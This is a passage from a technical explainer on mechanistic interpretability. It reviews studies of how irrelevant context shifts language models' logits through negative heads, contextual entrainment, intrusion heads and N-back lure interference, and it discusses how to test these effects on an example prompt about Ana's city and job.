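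McDougall and colleagues leave open why negative heads develop. The heads may develop to improve calibration, or to correct careless copying, with better calibration as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues also consider whether the heads counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read and write tokens. This can't be the full explanation, because negative heads also occur in models with separate matrices.

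Changing the question would help to show whether a component responds to a fact's irrelevance or to the model's confidence. Researchers can repeat the four measurements with the job question, for which "nurse" is the correct answer. A component that suppresses irrelevant facts should suppress her job more under the city question. A component that corrects overconfidence should suppress it more under the job question, because the model predicts "nurse" confidently only under that question.

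The evidence on GPT-2's negative heads fits the second pattern better. These heads lower the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John, and experiments by Campregher and colleagues show that they also suppress true statements the model should repeat.

### What a failed search can support

Suppose researchers replace each attention head in turn and never find a meaningful interaction. If the confidence intervals are narrow enough, they can rule out that a single head with no backup cancels much of the information about Ana's job on these prompts. Other forms of suppression remain possible.

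Suppression could be spread over many heads. If 15 heads each reduce the fact's influence by 0.1 logits, every individual result may fall within the margin the researchers chose to ignore, even though the total is 1.5 logits. Replacing groups of heads can reveal this, but a model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs alone. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, preferably on separate prompts, and compare them with random groups of the same size. Replacing too many heads may also damage the model so much that researchers can learn little about the fact from the result.

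Averaging across prompts can also hide suppression. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the word in the prompt when the answer is a place, but the remembered answer when it is a language. The head's average effect was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. A head could suppress some jobs and promote others, so researchers need to examine different kinds of fact separately.

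GPT-2's negative heads can serve as a positive control for the search because researchers already know that suppression occurs there. Searching only attention heads would miss suppression by feed-forward layers.

Researchers can also check whether there is anything to cancel by changing "nurse" to "pilot" in the text and measuring how much each component's direct contribution to the lead changes under the city question. If the absolute values of these changes add up to nearly zero, no large positive contribution is being offset by a large negative one. A component might still have removed the information about the job before any other component could turn it into a score for "nurse", and only an intervention on that component would show this.

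These tests concern the score of "nurse", so they don't show whether an unused fact weakens the heads supporting "Lisbon". The narrower claim that nothing cancels Ana's job is most convincing when a search finds no cancelling component and patching also shows that little of the job's content reaches the answer position.

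## When an ignored fact still changes the answer

When the question is about Ana's city, attention carries less information about her job, but that information can still change the logits without changing the answer. In that case, a researcher who considers only whether the fact is suppressed or not read out will pick the wrong explanation.

### Words from the context gain score

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give words higher scores (logits) because they appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by comparing the logits for a factual question with and without a short context before it. The context was a statement about a different subject, a statement on an unrelated topic, or a single random word such as "Promotion".

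The logit of the word from the context rose in all of these settings. These words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times as likely. Even then, they were often still much less likely than the correct answer.

The correct answer's logit fell slightly after an unrelated statement or a random word, except in the one instruction-tuned model. It rose after a true statement about the same kind of fact. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B's top predictions included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's language came first, the top prediction was "Spanish". The sentence about Russia shows that the answer should be the name of a language, even though it doesn't contain the answer itself.

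To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to switch off a small set of heads and give the correct word as large a lead as possible over the word from the context. For questions about capitals, the mask switched off 36 heads. The table shows averages on test questions, where the context named another country's capital.

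| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the context's capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the context's capital | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so accuracy would show almost no effect of the context. But the context raised the wrong capital from about 1,757th place to 38th.

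The test for a suppressor uses these same four measurements. The context adds 4.24 logits to the wrong capital with the heads on and 0.14 with them off, so the interaction (off minus on) is −4.10. A suppressor would make the interaction positive, so these heads do the opposite of suppressing the unused word, and a search limited to positive interactions would miss them.

Switching off the heads gives the correct capital a lead of 13.20 logits, larger than the 10.76 it has without any context, probably because the training rewarded any increase in this lead. The method selected different heads for different kinds of fact, between 30 and 110 for each.

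Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences in 26 models. Suppose the context *c* is "Paris is part of France." and the question *q* is "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measured how much the context raises the probability that the model responds by repeating the sentence about Paris, averaged over its tokens:

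$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

$\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token, and $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $c_i$. This score probably also includes some ordinary pattern completion. Once the response contains "Paris is part", a model can continue with "of France" by matching a phrase in the prompt. Niu and colleagues' measurement doesn't require the response to contain the start of the phrase.

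Liu and Chu then trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations in six models. They also made a shared mask from the heads that at least eight of the 16 masks switched off, 2% to 4% of all heads. The accuracy columns show changes from the unmodified models, which answered 77.5% of questions correctly without a context and 60.7% with one.

| Heads switched off | Sentence entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
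|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared across relations | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

Adding the context lowered the models' accuracy by 16.8 points. The masks that removed nearly all of the entrainment (the extra score for the context's words) recovered only 1.4 of those points, but they also damaged the models, since accuracy dropped even without context. The gentler shared mask halved the entrainment and recovered 3.8 points. Entrainment therefore seems to explain only part of the lost accuracy.

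In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain for a word from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the gain for a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. They suggest that larger models filter out false statements better but also copy more. Because they measured only the output, the smaller gain could mean either that a component cancels the word or that the heads copy less of it.

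### Accuracy can hide the effect

Some models stay accurate when the prompt contains many irrelevant rules. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models a four-step deduction and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, still answered every question correctly with 128 added rules, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% accuracy with 64. These scores don't show whether the added rules changed the logits.

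An unused fact may also affect how much reasoning a model writes out. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped distractors by their similarity to the question and found that models wrote longer reasoning and answered less accurately when the distractors were more similar. Longer distractors didn't make the reasoning longer, so the extra writing wasn't just a response to longer prompts. However, the questions may differ in difficulty between groups, which could explain part of the pattern.

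### An unrelated sentence lowers the right answer's score

Entrainment explains why words from the context score higher, but not why the correct answer scores lower. Kukreja and colleagues studied this drop in *The Intrusion Pathway* by comparing a question alone with the same question after an unrelated sentence of about 12 tokens or an unrelated paragraph of about 100. The main tests used factual questions and five base models, which have no instruction tuning.

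Feed-forward layers added about as much information related to the subject (Germany, in the question about its capital) with the unrelated text as without it, which suggests the model had not lost that information. Some attention heads copied the unrelated words to the answer position.

The researchers then examined heads in the middle layers that read answers from a helpful context. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in a helpful sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated filler. The researchers chose heads that attended strongly to helpful answers and weakly to unrelated text, which partly explains the contrast. Still, the result shows that such heads exist, and that the loss occurs even though they give the unrelated text little attention.

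To find where the loss can be reversed, they kept the unrelated text in the prompt and replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the answer position, with those from a run on the question alone. In the table, "lead" means how far the correct answer is ahead of its strongest competitor.

| Model | Unrelated text | Change in the correct answer's logit | Change in its lead | Share of the logit loss restored |
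|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence | −1.45 | −0.28 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paragraph | −1.88 | −1.20 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence | −0.71 | −0.11 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Paragraph | −1.57 | −0.73 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Sentence | −0.53 | −0.53 | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Paragraph | −1.23 | −0.90 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Sentence | −0.38 | −0.32 | 41% |
| GPT-2 XL | Paragraph | −1.72 | −1.26 | 53% |
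| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence | +0.52 | +0.33 | No loss |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paragraph | −0.48 | −0.79 | −6% |

Kukreja and colleagues summarise the result as recovery of 41% to 90%, but this holds for only four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the sentence raised the correct answer's logit, and the replacement had no reliable effect after the paragraph.

The correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor matters because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If every logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. In Llama, the sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 but reduced its lead by only 0.28, so the competitor shared most of the fall.

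Blocking the same heads from attending to the unrelated text raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17, even though replacing their outputs produced a large recovery. A head's output also depends on the information it takes from the question and on the vector at the answer position that determines where the head attends. Both can contain traces of the unrelated text. Replacing the heads' outputs removes the effect of these traces too, but blocking their attention to the unrelated text does not.

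The replacement also brings in support for the answer from an undisturbed run, so it shows a place where that support can repair the answer, which isn't necessarily where the damage began. When the context was helpful, the same replacement removed 33% to 87% of the context's benefit.

### Weaker support without suppression

Kukreja and colleagues next looked for individual heads involved in the loss. They gave each head a score

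$$s_h = \text{average of } a_h \cdot \max\left(0,\; d_h^{\text{alone}} - d_h^{\text{text}}\right)$$

where $a_h$ is its attention to the unrelated text, and $d_h$ is its direct contribution to the correct answer's logit, with the question alone or with the text added. They call the highest-scoring heads "intrusion heads". Most are in the last third of the layers.

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so the researchers could split it into a part from the unrelated sentence and a part from everything else. The table shows how 20 such heads changed when the researchers added the sentence.

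| Model | Support for the correct answer | Part from the sentence | Support for the sentence's words | Part from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The total support for the correct answer had to fall in most of these heads because the researchers selected them for that, so the informative result is how the loss divides among the tokens. The sentence's contribution is close to zero or positive in every model. It would be clearly negative if the heads read "computers" and wrote against "Berlin". Almost all of the lost support comes from the question's tokens and the answer position, which now contribute less to "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues therefore attribute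 the loss in these heads to weaker support rather than direct suppression.

In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention that went to the sentence was taken from the marker at the start of the text, which contributed little to the answer anyway. This shift in attention therefore probably doesn't explain why the heads read less from the question. In both models, the largest drop in what the heads read was from the answer position's own vector, so that vector's content had probably changed.

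A good part of this loss may come from having any text before the question, regardless of its content. When the researchers compared the unrelated text with neutral filler of the same length, the unrelated text's words still gained support, but the difference in support for the correct answer was much smaller.

The split also covers only the direct contributions of 20 heads. Another head or a feed-forward layer could still lower the correct answer's logit. Copy suppression, for instance, would need a separate test.

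Kukreja and colleagues also tried sentences about the same country but a different relation, which is much closer to Ana's case. They report that these sentences lowered the correct answer's logit too, but don't say by how much.

### Why masking ten heads can still help

In a later experiment, masking attention in about ten heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so this result doesn't contradict the small effect of blocking reads in the middle layers.

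| | Blocking reads in the middle layers | Masking ten selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Every attention head in the middle third | About ten intrusion heads, excluding those that read helpful context |
| Task | Short factual questions | Two sets of maths problems, questions over several passages, and medical questions |
| Distracting text | Unrelated sentences and paragraphs | Often on the same topic or of the same type as the useful text |
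| Measure | The correct answer's logit | Accuracy |

On the short factual questions, masking ten heads in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 after a sentence and 0.015 after a paragraph. The gain in accuracy probably depends on the harder tasks. Their distracting text often contains plausible wrong answers. Lowering the scores of those answers can change the result even if the correct answer's logit barely changes. Small changes can also add up when a model writes several tokens.

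The recovery was uneven. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama's accuracy on questions that draw on several passages fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, the mask made no difference. On the medical questions, the main reported recovery is 63%, but it is 45% in an appendix that compares the methods under the same conditions.

Masking shifts a head's attention to the rest of the prompt, so support for the correct answer can also rise even if nothing had been reducing it.

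None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads in Llama is among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. Kukreja and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups differ, but the evidence is weak because two random sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. The groups may well be different, but a stronger test would compare the effects of switching off each group.

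### Finding the right letter and reading the wrong one

The N-back task is used to study working memory in people. A participant sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. With *N* = 2, the last letter of "t, k, s, k" is a match. In "k, t, s, k" it isn't, because the earlier "k" is three places back. That earlier "k" is a lure, meaning a letter that matches the current one but is in the wrong place.

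In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave this task to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompts included three solved examples and the correct answers for all earlier letters. At *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

Gong trained linear probes to tell true matches from lures. At the best layer, their median AUC was 1.00, or almost perfect separation. The models' own preference for "match" over "no match" reached only 0.63, not much better than chance (0.5). The probes also correctly classified a median of 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

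The position information the models needed was available, but they made little use of it. A letter that shouldn't have mattered also changed the answer. Missing readout and interference can therefore both contribute to the same error.

When models missed a true match at *N* = 2, the most important heads attended elsewhere in only 16% of cases. But when a lure fooled the models, a letter next to the target got more attention than the target in over 90% of cases. Gong explains that these heads attend to a match for the current letter, which on a lure trial is in the wrong position. The models then fail to use the information about that position.

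### Two ways to improve the answer

Gong measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which shows how well a model separates matches from non-matches. If *H* is the share of matches it correctly reports, and *F* is the share of non-matches it wrongly reports as matches, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that guesses has equal *H* and *F*, so its d′ is 0, even if it nearly always answers "no match". A model that reports 81% of true matches and 23% of non-matches as matches has a d′ of 0.88 − (−0.74) = 1.62.

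If the heads were reading the wrong letter because their attention was too spread out, sharpening it should help. Gong did this in the three most important heads by dividing their raw attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. If other letters were instead interfering with the decision, weakening those letters should help.

To weaken them, Gong took the average activation for each of the 20 letters. The differences between these averages span 19 directions, which encode the letter's identity. At every layer, Gong removed half of this content from every earlier letter except the target:

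$$h' = h - \tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu)UU^\top$$

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average over all letters, and *U* contains the 19 directions.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the distractors' letter content | +0.46 |
| Remove a random 19-dimensional part instead | −0.03 |
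| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

Removing half of the distractors' letter content helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and *N* that Gong analysed. The random control shows that removing 19 random directions isn't enough, and the target control shows that the models need the target's letter content. The improvement came from fewer false matches. In the tests at *N* = 2 and 3, the median share of non-matches that models reported as matches fell from 23% to 9%, while the share of true matches they reported rose from 81% to 83%.

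A simple model of the decision explains why weakening the distractors helps:

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

*S* is the useful signal, *α* is the share of distractor content removed, and *β* is the bias that distractors introduce. Lures make *β* negative because they push non-matches towards "match". The first variance is the variation in the decision caused by distractors, and the second is the variation caused by other noise. Removing distractor content reduces both the bias and the first variance. The formula therefore predicts that removing all of it should work best, but in practice removing half worked better. Complete removal may disrupt something else that the models need.

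The comparison with sharpening isn't quite fair, because sharpening changed three heads while the removal changed every layer. Gong also tried changing all heads at once, and sharper attention was best in only two of 30 cases, so sharpening probably didn't fail only because it covered too few heads. If a head already attends to a lure, sharpening its attention may make it draw more information from the lure.

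A larger limitation is that the removal spares the target letter, so the experimenter has to know which letter the model should use. Weakening all the others also singles out the target, and some of the gain may come from this hint. The experiment is good evidence that distractor letters influence the decision, but it doesn't provide a fix, which would have to find the target without the experimenter's help.

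### Measuring the effect on Ana's answer

For Ana's prompt, researchers should record the logits of "Lisbon", "nurse" and the wrong city with the highest logit, once with the sentence about her job and once with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. Comparing the two runs shows whether mentioning her job raises the logit of "nurse" and whether it shrinks the lead of "Lisbon", the right answer, over the wrong city.

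If the logit for "Lisbon" falls, researchers still need to find out why. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to that logit when the prompt doesn't mention a job. The sentence about her job could just take attention away from "Lisbon", or the head could also lower the logit for "Lisbon" when it attends to "nurse". The table gives invented contributions for these two cases, assuming "nurse" gets 20% of the head's attention.

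| Cause | No job sentence | Job sentence added | Output from "nurse" removed, other attention unchanged | Attention to "nurse" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention to "Lisbon" | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Less attention, and output against "Lisbon" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Blocking attention to "nurse" raises the score of "Lisbon" in both cases, so it can't show that "Lisbon" was suppressed. Removing only the part of the head's output that comes from "nurse", without redistributing its attention, raises the score only if that part was lowering it.

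The job could also change what the question's tokens contain before this head reads them. Blocking those tokens from attending to the job sentence in earlier layers would test this. Blocking also redistributes their attention, so blocking their attention to the neutral sentence instead is a useful control.
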